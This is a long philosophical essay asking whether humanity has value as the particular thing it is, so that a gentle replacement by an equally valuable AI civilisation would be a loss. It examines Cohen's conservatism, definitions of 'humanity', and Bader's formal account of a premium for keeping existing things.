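# Valuing humanity itself or the value it carries: Cohen, Scheffler and the question of AI replacement

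## The question and the distinctions it needs

Most philosophical writing on human extinction is about whether it would be bad, and how bad. A narrower question is whether humanity matters as the particular thing it is, so that its end would be a loss even if something equally good took its place. G. A. Cohen, Johann Frick, Samuel Scheffler and Bernard Williams have given the main arguments that it does. The question bears on artificial intelligence because of successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take over from humanity, even if humanity ends.

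Suppose that people gradually and freely stop having children. Everyone then alive lives a full life, and the last human being dies in her sleep at a great age. A civilisation of AI systems carries on. It has as much happiness, knowledge and moral decency as the human future would have had, and art of the same quality. These stipulations imply nothing about present systems, and whether a machine could be happy is a separate dispute. Call the imagined successor a *value-equivalent AI*. Is there anything to regret once it has replaced humanity?

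The ending has to be gentle, with nobody dying early, so that any regret about it must come from something other than killing or early death. Killing everyone would wrong the people killed, and almost any moral theory condemns it. Chappell points out in *Value Receptacles* that even a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, can count an early death as worse than the mere absence of later happiness, because it cuts off a person's plans and projects.

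### Things and the value they have

Those who find something to regret rely on a distinction between a valuable thing and the value it has. The thing (a statue, a person, perhaps humanity) is the *bearer* of value, and the statue's beauty is the value it bears. In a *replacement*, one bearer is lost and another of equal or greater value arrives. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, illustrates this distinction with a view that some readers find in Plato's *Symposium*. On this reading, Diotima argues that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another, so the right object of love is beauty itself rather than any particular beautiful person. A lover who accepted this would have no complaint if an equally beautiful stranger replaced the person they loved.

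A thing can also have value in different ways. It has *instrumental* value if it is useful for getting something else, *intrinsic* value if its value depends only on what it is like in itself, and *final* value if it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means. Philosophers long treated the last two as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2003), for example, gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as phrases for the same value. But Langton (2007), discussing Christine Korsgaard's work, explains that they differ. Whether value is intrinsic depends on where it comes from, the thing itself or some other source. Whether it is final depends on how we value the thing, for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The opposite of intrinsic is therefore extrinsic, and a thing might have value that is both extrinsic and final.

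The standard example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, hold that an admirer may value it for its own sake because it was hers. A perfect copy would lack that value. So the dress has final value because of its history rather than its fabric. They say the same of Napoleon's hat and of a gun used at Verdun, and they take from the environmental philosopher John O'Neill the case of a wilderness that is valuable because no human has touched it.

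One objection is that the dress is only a means, because owning it gives the admirer an indirect connection with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how the admirer came to value the dress without being what she values it for. I think the wilderness is a better example than the dress, because it would keep its value for people who could never visit it and so could never use it to make contact with anything.

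A subtler objection is that what has value is the fact that Diana's dress exists, rather than the dress. Her ownership is then part of that fact, and the value becomes intrinsic again. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this gets the order of explanation backwards, because the dress's existence matters only if the dress does. They also trace the objection to the assumption that the only proper response to value is to bring about more of it. On that assumption, only facts can have value, since nobody can bring about a dress except by bringing it about that the dress exists. But people also cherish, protect and respect objects and one another. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not explain why some relations confer final value and others do not. Michael Zimmerman had asked why a stamp's rarity should confer it when the stamp's usefulness for sending letters does not, and they concede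 that the worry is fair but do not answer it.

Humanity's final value may rest on human qualities, such as the capacity for thought and love, which an AI civilisation could in principle match. Or it may rest partly on humanity's history, which no successor could have.

### Two kinds of reason

A *pro tanto* reason counts in favour of an act, though other reasons can outweigh it. If one outcome holds more value than another, that is a pro tanto reason to bring it about. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, notes that this modest claim has support well beyond consequentialism, the view that morality requires whatever act brings about the most good. W. D. Ross accepted it too, though he thought there were also other kinds of moral reasons. The case for keeping humanity rests on an opposing pro tanto reason, which could be a good one and still be outweighed by a large enough gain in value.

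A *partial* reason is one that a person has because of their own relations and attachments, and that a detached observer may lack. Bradford's example is a four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator door. The child's parent has a reason to keep it, and any reason a visitor has is for the parent's sake. But Bradford thinks everyone has a reason to preserve Shakespeare folios.

It matters a good deal which of these humanity resembles. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons are liable to reverse over time and favour hastening extinction. If he is right, humans could have strong reason to resist a successor of equal value even if a neutral observer had none.

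### The replacement test

To distinguish concern for a bearer of value from concern for the value it bears, we can imagine replacing the bearer with another that has the same amount and kind of value, and ask whether there is still reason for regret. The kind of value has to stay the same because someone who mourns a cathedral replaced by an equally valuable hospital may only miss a kind of value that hospitals lack.

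Nebel imagines that you find a $10 bill on the footpath. As you pick it up, a $10 bill of your own flies out of your pocket and lands in the hands of the stranger who dropped the first. Neither of you has any reason to regret the exchange, because money is valuable only as a means.

Something can have final value and still be replaceable. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but another would do just as well. Bradford remarks that dessert tomorrow can make up for going without it today, and Chappell is indifferent between equally pleasant massages of the left foot and the right. So proving that humanity has final value would not yet show that replacing it leaves anything to regret.

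A friend is the clearest case of something we value for itself, not only for the value it carries. If your friend dies and you meet someone just as funny and loyal, you have a new friend but have still lost the old one. Some of your reason for regret is partial, since it comes from the friendship. You also have an impartial reason, because, as Bradford observes, everyone has reasons regarding every person simply because he or she is a person. A stranger who hears of the death therefore has some reason to be sorry too.

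Philosophers disagree about whether we have reason to keep a valuable thing when we could replace it with something better. Cohen thought that someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one mistreats the first, as if it were a mere container for beauty. In Bradford's example, a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel, and the best living architects and artists build a new chapel with even more impressive art. The world then holds at least as much artistic value as before, but surely there is still reason to be sad.

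Most people will agree about the chapel, but the case may not test what it needs to, because the new chapel has nothing by Michelangelo in it and so a kind of value is lost along with the bearer. Nebel offers a cleaner case. You own a dress of Diana's and lose it while acquiring another that was also hers and is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel doubts that you have more to regret here than you would if both dresses were merely useful. When both objects share the same kind of history, the preference for the original weakens, at least for dresses. The same difficulty arises with humanity, since a successor can be as valuable as humanity without having its past, and regret at the replacement might be regret for that past.

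The test also measures nothing stronger than regret. Nebel grants that there may be reason for regret when a sandcastle disappears, but denies that anyone has reason to make sandcastles last as long as possible.

Intuition is a poor guide to where humanity belongs, because everyone who has so far given an opinion on the loss of humanity is human. The loss of a friend is different, since an outsider can judge whether it matters to anyone but you.

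### Why a maximiser sees no loss

On one familiar view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the things in it, and the test always comes out as it does for a banknote. Let *h* be the value of humanity's future, *a* the value of the AI civilisation and *r* the value of everything else. The outcome is worth *r* + *h* if humanity continues and *r* + *a* if the AI civilisation replaces it. By stipulation *a* = *h*, so the totals are equal, and a person whose sole aim is the highest total has no reason to prefer either. If *a* were even slightly greater than *h*, that person would have to favour the replacement.

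Nebel compares value, on this view, to mass. If you exchange one three-gram object for another, no mass is lost. In the best-known image of this view, which Chappell quotes, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer compares sentient beings to receptacles and says it does not matter if one breaks, so long as the contents pass to another without spilling.

The argument depends on the premise that only the amount of value counts in ranking outcomes, but a maximiser can reject that premise. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that a ranking could give weight to how long valuable things last. Such a ranking may place a world that keeps humanity above one that replaces humanity with an equally valuable successor. Someone who accepts it could maximise the good and still oppose the replacement, but could not calculate a world's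 value by adding up the values of the things in it.

Chappell argues that a utilitarian can make the same choices with a different attitude. He describes Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she is as indifferent as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this is a deep moral mistake but denies that a utilitarian has to make it. Connie can care about each person's welfare separately, as two distinct goods of equal weight, and then she will feel torn instead of indifferent. Whoever she fails to save is a real loss, which saving the other outweighs or balances but does not cancel.

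This seems right about Connie, but it gives much less support for preserving humanity. The goods on Chappell's list are the welfare of individuals, and the gentle extinction described above leaves no existing individual worse off. The human beings who miss out are merely possible people, and Chappell allows that one perhaps cannot want them to exist for their own sakes, only "for the sake of the world". Regret of this sort would not favour humanity either, because if humanity continued, there would be possible AI minds to regret in the same way. To favour human beings, one has to hold that humanity itself matters, or that people stand in some relation to it that they do not have to its successor.

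The arguments for treating humanity as different rest on different grounds. Cohen held that we have reason to keep existing things that have value of their own, and Frick, in Mogensen's summary, counts humanity among them because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Scheffler thinks that people have reason to preserve the valuable things that they themselves value, and he also argues that our own lives depend on people who will live after us. For Williams, a human being may be loyal to humanity because it is her own kind. If Cohen and Frick are right, anyone able to recognise humanity's value has a reason to keep it, which would include the AI civilisation, whereas Williams's loyalty gives a reason only to human beings.

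## What "humanity" names

Most people would say the gentle extinction ends humanity. Humanity survives it under a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses, because the AI systems that carry on also count as humanity. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to keep humanity only because they mean different things by the word, which has at least five possible meanings.

### Five candidates

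In its narrowest sense, "humanity" names the people now alive. They will all be dead in about 120 years whether or not anybody has children, so no one who hopes that humanity will last for millennia can be using the word in this sense. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) warns that extinction would destroy "our potential". In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns considers what this means in her own case. She is forty, can expect about forty-three more years, and doubts that she will make a scientific discovery in that time. Ord's "our" includes her, yet he must be talking about something that outlasts her. An AI could not join the people now alive unless one of them could move their mind to a machine.

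More often people mean the species *Homo sapiens*, which ends when its last member dies. Software cannot belong to it, though something artificial might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* explains that an organism belongs to the species through its place in a network of reproduction, not through any particular trait, so people who lack legs or the capacity for language are still biologically human. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, therefore suggested that a synthetic creature could count as human if it had offspring with ordinary humans.

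A species is one part of a longer line of descent, and someone might care more about the whole line than about the species. Wilson, in *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, defines a lineage as a sequence of reproducing entities. Ours began on Earth, when it split from its nearest relatives an estimated 150,000 years ago. If our descendants evolve into something else, *Homo sapiens* will be extinct although the lineage continues, and Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in that. The lineage ends only when nobody in it leaves offspring. An AI would belong to it only if building a machine counts as having descendants.

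"Humanity" can also mean a form of life, with its languages, its customs and its memory of the past. This form of life is probably younger than the species, so human beings may have existed for tens of thousands of years without much of what we now think of as human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that symbol use, complex toolmaking and coordinated hunting may have become fully established only about 50,000 years ago, and that agriculture came about 12,000 years ago. A form of life ends when nobody passes it on, even if births continue. An AI could in principle take it up, since learning a language or remembering a war requires no particular ancestry.

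Finally, "humanity" can name a set of capacities, such as reason, language and responsiveness to moral argument. Kant usually wrote of "rational beings", of whom humans were only one kind, and Aquinas counted angels and God as persons too. Humanity in this sense ends when nobody with these capacities is left. It would include an AI that had them and exclude some members of our own species.

### Individual or kind

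Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what sort of thing a species is. Gold is a *kind*. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it forms, and if every gold atom vanished tomorrow, there could still be gold later. Species were once thought to be kinds too, with organisms belonging to a species because of the traits they shared. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is instead an *individual*, a single thing with a location and a history, like a particular tree. On this view, "Homo sapiens" is a proper name, like "Jupiter", and a human being is a part of the species, much as a cell is part of a body, rather than an *instance* of it.

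Hull defended the same view. According to Brigandt in *Biological Species*, it remains the dominant view, at least among biologists. The main reason for it is evolution. Species evolve because their organisms vary, so there need be no trait or gene that all human beings have and nothing else has. Heredity holds a species together, and heredity depends on contact. So a species, unlike a chemical element such as nitrogen, can exist at one moment only if it or a parent species existed just before and close by.

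Hull concluded that extinction is final by definition, not merely because a species is very unlikely to evolve twice. On this view, as the TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* explains, if all humans died next year, humans could never arise again. Creatures just like us might evolve, but they would not be human. If *Homo sapiens* is instead a kind, those creatures would be human.

Stephen Schwartz imagined beings genetically indistinguishable from us who evolved on a distant planet, or whom scientists made in a laboratory without using human DNA, and claimed that we would plainly count them as *Homo sapiens*. Hull replied that taxonomists require a species to be monophyletic, meaning that its organisms share a common origin. Crane (2004), in *On the Metaphysics of Species*, finds this inconclusive. Taxonomists may follow this rule only because the same genes practically never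 evolve twice. If the same genes often evolved repeatedly, biologists might want to say that the dodo had evolved several times.

Crane also rejects a second argument for finality. According to this argument, a species can have no gaps because it must be able to evolve by natural selection, which requires an unbroken chain of parents and offspring. But an automobile must be able to propel itself, which requires fuel, and it is still an automobile when its tank is empty. Similarly, a gap in descent would show only that nothing evolved across the gap.

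The question has become practical because some biologists hope to produce a mammoth by editing elephant DNA. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, argue that a species might return from extinction even if it is an individual. A watchmaker can take a watch apart and put it together again, and on one view the watch does not exist in between. This example supports their case. An individual can perhaps exist again after a gap, but a copy of it is always a different individual. The reassembled watch is the old watch because it is made of the old parts, and another watch of the same model would not be. Similarly, there would be a fair case that humanity had come back if frozen embryos grew into people a thousand years after the last death, but a much weaker one if similar creatures evolved independently in another galaxy.

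This matters for replacement because no AI civilisation could be a second instance of an individual. At most, AI systems could become part of the humanity that already exists. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow as old ones die. The forest survives as individual trees are replaced, but clearing it and planting a different one elsewhere would destroy it. If beeches slowly took over an oak forest, it would be hard to say whether the old forest had survived. The same doubt would arise if AI systems gradually outnumbered and then outlasted human beings.

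If humanity is a kind, it can have new instances, and whether an AI civilisation could be one depends on how the kind is defined. It could be one if the kind is rational life, but not if membership requires human genes.

Crane describes two ways a species, considered as an individual, might last through time. It may be wholly present at each moment, as we tend to think a person is. *Homo sapiens* then consists of the living and the remains of the dead, so Crane's great-grandmother is no longer part of it, though her bones are. Or a species may stretch through time and have earlier and later parts, so that the dead belong to it as fully as the living. Extinction would destroy the species on the first view, but on the second it would end the species as the last page ends a novel. That might still be a great loss if the novel were unfinished.

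This biology does not settle what anyone should value. A person can agree with Ghiselin that our species is an individual and still value only the thinking and music-making that its parts happen to do.

### Humans without humanity

Finneron-Burns uses three cases to argue that the survival of the species is not enough for humanity to survive. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. A total utilitarian would prefer this to extinction if the survivors' lives were worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and concludes that humanity is over although the species is not. She notes that even Bostrom would call a future with only a small and miserable population an existential catastrophe.

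The case supports less than she claims. A couple who talk, tell their children stories and remember the world before the catastrophe still have reason and some culture. They have lost nearly all of humanity's prospects, but a dying patient with no prospects is still alive. She also grants that nobody can say how many people it takes to make up humanity. She thinks this vagueness counts against defining humanity as human beings collectively, but a definition that requires culture and flourishing is vague in the same way.

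The Stupid Virus case is more convincing. A virus spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They go on eating, mating and raising young, but without complex language, art or science. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Parfit's description of people who think human extinction would be terrible because it would cut off the sciences, the arts and moral progress. She argues that such people have no ground for preferring the virus to extinction, since the virus would cut off the same things. Most readers will probably agree that something worth calling humanity has gone. But suppose the virus dies out after three generations and children start to speak again. We would naturally say that humanity had recovered, not that a new humanity had begun. If so, the capacities may make humanity valuable, while the lineage makes it the same humanity before and after.

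In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns says that humanity has then ended if flourishing is part of what humanity is, but that it still exists and has only lost its value if flourishing is what makes it valuable. She finds it unclear which view Johann Frick has in mind when he writes that we have reason to ensure that humanity "survives in a flourishing state", but she thinks that on either view he should not regard extinction in Hell on Earth as bad.

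The second description seems better. Victims of a world tyranny could reasonably say that humanity was suffering, and humanity must still exist to suffer. If flourishing were part of the definition, we also couldn't ask whether humanity might lose its value, because anything that had lost its value would no longer count as humanity. That is awkward when the question is whether humanity is worth keeping.

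In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) imagines human generations that hatch only after their parents have died. Each knows nothing of the people before it and has to start from scratch. Frick says the species survives, but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". Descent continues and so do the capacities, since each generation can reason and make its own music. Finneron-Burns takes the loss to be that of people's connection with those who came before them and those who will come after.

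Frick says "a lot", not "all", so he seems to treat shared memory as one component of humanity among several. But the case is a problem for anyone who wants to define humanity biologically. An AI civilisation that spoke human languages, read Homer and knew how the First World War began would have what the hatchlings lack. If humanity is a form of life with a culture and a memory, that civilisation would have a better claim than the hatchlings to carry humanity on.

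### Humanity without humans

Finneron-Burns then asks us to imagine a world without human bodies, in which either everyone has uploaded their minds or AI systems have become conscious by themselves. In Bostrom's description of uploading, a computer emulates the processes of a particular brain and so preserves that person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. In both scenarios, the machines make discoveries, feel emotions and live longer than we do, without disease or physical pain. If humanity is a set of capacities, it has survived even though every human organism has died.

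Bostrom and Ord both allow "humanity" to include beings outside our species. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and denies that species boundaries determine what we have reason to value. He thinks a change in our descendants might be very desirable even if it left them unable to interbreed with us. Ord usually means human beings by "humanity", but only because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he writes, the word "should be taken to include them".

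Finneron-Burns disagrees, concluding that humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if the bodies go, however capable the machines are. She recognises that she must explain why bodies matter, and follows Bernard Williams in arguing that it may make no difference to the universe which species has these capacities, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She also says that her definition reflects what many people value about humanity and has plausible implications for when humanity has gone extinct.

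She treats uploads and independent AI systems together, but they raise different problems for her. If uploading works as Bostrom describes, the machines have the memories and characters of people who once had bodies, and perhaps they *are* those people. Her definition would then imply that humanity had gone extinct although nobody had died, which is hard to accept. An AI that was never a human being doesn't raise this difficulty, and her verdict on it agrees with ordinary usage.

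Her further conclusion, that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction, does not follow from her definition. Even if an AI civilisation is not humanity, it may be far better than an empty planet, just as a hospital on the site of a lost cathedral is better than rubble. We can use a definition to establish that humanity has ended, but we need a separate argument to establish how much has been lost.

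The same applies to Bostrom and Ord. Someone who would grieve over the end of human beings will not change her mind because Ord also uses "humanity" for their successors. She can give up the word and say that she wanted human beings to survive.

### A second humanity

Schwartz used the distant planet to test how we use a species name, but we can also use it to test what we value. Suppose the planet holds an exact duplicate of humanity. Its people evolved independently, with the same genes as ours, and their history has matched ours in every detail, down to a man just like Michelangelo who painted a ceiling just like the Sistine Chapel's. The two populations never meet. Then ours dies out, as gently as before. If there is still a loss, we value a particular, this humanity, but if there is none, we value a type, which the duplicate keeps in existence.

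The test can mislead if the duplicate exists alongside our humanity, because when ours ends, a person who values the type and wants as many examples of it as possible will also see a loss. We can avoid this by supposing that the duplicate's history begins just as ours ends, so that there is never more than one humanity. Asking which of two existing humanities we would rather save would not help either. Most of us would probably save our own, but that might show only that we are partial to it. A visitor from a third planet would be torn between the two if they valued each as a particular, but would not mind which survived if they valued only the type.

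The last human beings would surely find some comfort in learning of the duplicate, which suggests that part of what they value is a type. The comfort might not be complete, but any remaining regret might be for humanity's past. Unlike Nebel's second dress, the duplicate people do not share the original's past, since nobody among them, past or present, ever met the real Michelangelo.

The definitions classify this case in unexpectedly different ways. Finneron-Burns remarks that if humanity is simply human beings collectively, groups living independently on different planets would all be one humanity, so humanity would not have ended if the duplicate survived. For Hull, the duplicates are not *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's definition also excludes them, even though they are exactly like us, because they do not originate on Earth, yet it would include an AI built in California. He looks beyond the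 species because he thinks the species boundary does not track value, but it is hard to see why the planet of origin would track it any better.

Frick's position depends on how we read his phrase "ongoing instantiation of the universal". A universal can have many instances, as redness does, so taken literally the phrase puts him on the side of the type. If our population ended while the duplicates lived, the universal would still have an instance, without interruption. This reading also fits his hatching generations, even though what they lack is a connection with their own past. Having generations that remember one another is itself a feature that many populations could share, and the duplicates have it.

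Some of his other language fits better if "humanity" names a particular. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says that cherishing or protecting a thing does not commit us to wanting more instances of it. Her example is a particular, the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting another.

If Frick does mean a universal, he has to say which one. An AI could not instantiate the universal *human being*. But Frick thinks humanity is special because of its complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history, and an AI civilisation might have all of these. It would then have every feature he gives as a reason for valuing the universal, without being human.

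## Cohen's case for keeping valuable things

On G. A. Cohen's view, there would be a reason to keep humanity even if an AI civilisation had every feature that makes humanity valuable. Features such as rationality or a sense of history may explain why a thing is worth having, but Cohen thought that once the thing exists, both it and its features matter. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", which holds even when something more valuable could replace it. Most of his examples are much smaller than humanity, and the one that started him on the subject was an Oxford college.

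### All Souls and the socialist

Cohen held a chair in political theory at All Souls College until 2008. He worked out his case for conservatism in response to a proposal that the college accept outside money, according to Otsuka's (2012) *Editor's Preface* to Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*. A version called *A Truth in Conservatism* existed by November 2007. Harry Brighouse (2007) recommended it for its substance and humour in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber.

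Late in drafting the paper, Cohen replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college because he feared critics would mock him for defending an elite institution to which he belonged. The version published in 2011, after his death, uses the fictional college. Otsuka restored All Souls in the 2012 reprint, remarking that he was preserving a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

Cohen thought All Souls College should refuse a reform that would make it better at promoting research but destroy its identity, as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) explain in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*. He was using "identity" in a loose social and cultural sense. He allowed for some change, but wanted the college to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". Pugh and colleagues note that plumbing and electricity improved the college without making it a different place. Turning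 the chapel into a gym, they argue, would threaten its identity, and so would building a glass tower in the middle of the main quad, however slowly it went up.

A college is more like humanity than a statue is, because both outlast their members. All Souls remains the same college as fellows retire and others arrive. Cohen's reason to keep humanity is likewise compatible with great change in humanity, as long as it remains humanity.

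A socialist who wants to keep existing things faces a difficulty, because so much of what exists is unjust. Cohen answers this partly by limiting the bias to things that have value, so it does not protect injustice. But some valuable things depend on injustice. A great estate, for example, might survive only because its owner underpays the people who look after it. Cohen held that justice always trumps the bias in such conflicts. He could therefore defend what he called small-c conservatism while remaining, in Otsuka's words, "adamantly opposed" to the Conservative Party.

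Because Cohen gives justice priority over keeping valuable things, he would have to accept the gentle extinction if the only way to prevent it were to force people to have children, and if forcing them were unjust. His argument could at most give people a reason to choose to have children. Pugh and colleagues infer that Cohen should also support strong forms of genetic enhancement, because he believed that justice requires removing the influence of brute luck on what people have, and nobody chooses their talents. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a society might instead compensate people for their bad luck and leave their genes alone. But their argument does show that his conservatism doesn't rule out altering human nature.

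### Particular value, personal value and the given

Cohen distinguishes three ideas within conservatism. One is finding *particular value* in something, which means valuing it as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value it carries. The thing must have value of its own, and the person who values it needs no special connection with it. Pugh and colleagues give the example of Michelangelo's *David*.

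*Personal value* depends on a special relation between a thing and the person who values it. A bride may keep her wedding dress for life because she was married in it, even if it isn't beautiful and she could easily buy a finer one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a psychological basis for reasons like this. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment is painful.

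Cohen's remaining idea is that we must accept some things as given, because not everything can or should be shaped to our aims. He imagines a man who keeps replacing the defective bits of his body, including some in his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, until much of him is artificial. Cohen calls this "surely a ghastly scenario". Pugh and colleagues are less sure, and they note that Cohen's idea is close to Michael Sandel's well-known complaint that human enhancement expresses a drive to mastery.

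Cohen himself applied the ideas of particular and personal value to human beings. In a discussion of genetic alteration, not extinction, he asked whether he would want to remove envy from human nature if he could. He answered that he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes us the particular creatures we cherish. He then gave two separate reasons for preserving human beings: they "exhibit a certain form of value", and "they are us".

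The reason from particular value applies only if there is a particular thing to value. Pugh and colleagues object that only individual human beings exist, not some abstract "humanity", and that future human beings do not exist yet. The objection fails if humanity is a single individual with a history, as Ghiselin and Hull thought a species was, because there is then one existing thing to keep, and future people would be later parts of it. If humanity is a kind, the objection is serious, because the only particulars left to cherish are the people now alive, and the gentle extinction does them no harm.

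Cohen used "existing" to cover future things as well as present ones, since he thought we can respect or abuse both. But as Bader (2013) interprets him in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a future thing qualifies only if it will exist whatever we choose. Future human beings do not meet that condition when we are choosing whether there will be any. So Cohen's argument has to be about humanity itself, not its future members one by one.

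The reason from personal value doesn't face this problem with living people, who can stand in a special relation to their own kind. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the relation is *our* long biological history, in which human nature took its present form. This reason is partial, so the AI systems would lack it, though they might come to value human beings through a different relation, as their makers. If the relation mattered only because breaking it hurts, as in Quigley's account of attachment, it would matter to the last few generations, but nobody would be left to feel the pain after the gentle extinction.

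The idea of accepting the given applies least well to the gentle extinction, in which nobody is shaping anything and people just have fewer children, and then none. It counts against redesigning people, and perhaps against a deliberate programme to phase them out. But someone who took it seriously might even conclude that a declining species should accept its decline. If Cohen has an impartial reason for keeping humanity, it has to come from particular value, the subject of most of his paper.

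### The argument from cherishing

Cohen writes of "intrinsic value", but his argument needs only final value. It runs as follows.

1. Whatever has final value is worth cherishing.
2. A thing is worth cherishing only if there is reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. Someone who cares only about the value in things never has reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such.
4. So caring only about the value in things is a mistake, and we are right to be biased in favour of the existing things that have it.

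The words "as such" exclude a kind of regret that anybody can feel. If fire destroys a painting by Tintoretto, a person who cares only about beauty will be sorry that the world now has less of it. If that person is given a slightly better Picasso the next morning, they have nothing left to be sorry about, because they regretted only that the painting had gone without a replacement. Cohen thinks that people who would happily trade the Tintoretto for the Picasso do not cherish the Tintoretto at all, but treat it as a vessel for aesthetic value.

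Cohen supports the second premise by comparing the words "value" and "cherish". On acquiring something valuable, one can properly say, "I shall value this until something better comes along." If "cherish" replaces "value", the sentence might still be a true prediction, since people's affections change, but nobody could use it to express a decision to cherish something. A driver could say he will value a new car until something better comes along, but a bridegroom who said this about his bride would have misunderstood the commitment he was making. Cohen finds the same thought in love songs. Someone who loves me should do more than admire my virtues, which other people may have too. I want that person to love me as "*the* bearer of them that I am".

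This seems right about cherishing, but it creates a difficulty for Cohen, who allows that a large enough gain in value can justify a replacement. "I shall cherish this until something *much* better comes along" hardly sounds more like cherishing than the same sentence without "much". Cohen responds that we ought to lament what we give up. A museum that gave up its Tintoretto for something far greater might have cherished it all along if it mourned the loss, but not if it made the exchange cheerfully.

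But if cherishing a thing is compatible with giving it up, the first three premises establish only a reason for regret, whereas Cohen concludes that we have reason to *keep* things. The inference from regret to keeping is natural but can fail. If destroying a painting would be regrettable in itself, that is presumably some reason not to destroy it, but this doesn't hold for Nebel's sandcastle.

The third premise is easier to defend, but it is true only of people who care solely about total value. Chappell's Connie cared about each person's welfare as a separate good, and someone could care in the same way about the beauty of the Tintoretto and the beauty of the Picasso. This person would regret losing the Tintoretto's beauty and still make the exchange.

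The first premise is much more doubtful. A pleasant sensation has final value, but nobody thinks we should cherish each one. Cohen can weaken the premise by reading "worth cherishing" as a permission, since there are far more fine paintings than anyone has time to cherish, but the sensation is still a counterexample. He needs to explain which valuable things are worth cherishing. Nebel would limit the reason to beings for whom things can go well or badly, which excludes paintings.

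A critic might go further and say that cherishing is appropriate only towards what we are already attached to. Particular value would then reduce to personal value. But suppose a flood destroys a Tintoretto in a sealed cellar that no living person knows about, and on the same day a slightly better painter finishes a slightly better picture in another country. No attachment has been broken. On Cohen's view there is still something to regret, a claim central to his position that he would have to give up if the critic were right. Readers who agree with Cohen have grounds for holding that the end of humanity would be regrettable even from outside, while those who disagree will have to rest the case for humanity on our being human, or on some difference between humanity and a painting.

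### What the preference costs

Cohen declined to say how strong the bias should be. In a passage that Brighouse quotes from the 2007 version, Cohen explains that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients should go into a cake than about the proportions. Brighouse disagreed. He thought that how much one value weighs against another is also a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when they decide what to do. The philosopher Tom Hurka, replying under the post, took a middle position, saying that philosophers often compare values in a general way but seldom try to be exact.

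Any numbers are therefore invented, but they make the structure of the view clear. Bader states the rule as follows. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(*x*) the premium for keeping the existing thing. The replacement should go ahead only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

For example, an existing statue might be worth 100, with a premium of 10 for keeping it. A sculptor offers to melt it down and make a new one worth 105. The gain is 5, which is less than the premium, so a conservative refuses. If the new statue would be worth 115, the gain is 15 and the conservative accepts, with regret. A maximiser accepts both offers.

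To a maximiser, refusing the first offer leaves the world 5 units worse off. Cohen admitted this loss and called conservatism "an expensive taste", since people who have it give up some value to avoid losing the things that bear it. The losses can also add up. Suppose sculptors learn from each statue how to make the next, and can improve by only 5 units at a time. A maximiser who accepts each replacement will have a statue worth 150 after ten rounds. The conservative refuses the first replacement and stays at 100 for good, although he would gladly have gone from 100 to 150 in one step.

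If the order is reversed, the statue worth 105 already exists and the sculptor proposes to turn it into the one worth 100. Everyone refuses, including the conservative. So the conservative ends up with whichever statue was made first, even though the two statues and their values are the same in both cases.

Replacing something with an equally valuable thing gains nothing, so a premium of any size on keeping the original is enough to decide against it. On Cohen's view, then, humanity should not be replaced by an AI of equal value, however small the premium. His paper gives no way to settle the harder case of a successor much better than humanity. The verdict in the equal case depends entirely on humanity having come first. If a machine civilisation had existed first, and human beings of equal value could take its place, Cohen's reason would favour keeping the machines. It would also favour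 keeping them after they had replaced us. If the last human beings had left frozen embryos behind, and reviving humanity meant closing down the AI civilisation, a conservative would have a reason to leave the embryos frozen.

Bader thinks that this dependence on history leads to trouble. Suppose three possible statues are worth 100, 105 and 112, and the conservative adds a premium of 10 to whichever one exists. If the first exists, he should refuse to replace it with the second but agree to replace it with the third. Now suppose he wrongly replaces it with the second. Switching to the third would then gain only 7, which is less than the premium, so he should keep the second and has nothing to correct, even though he should have chosen the third at the start.

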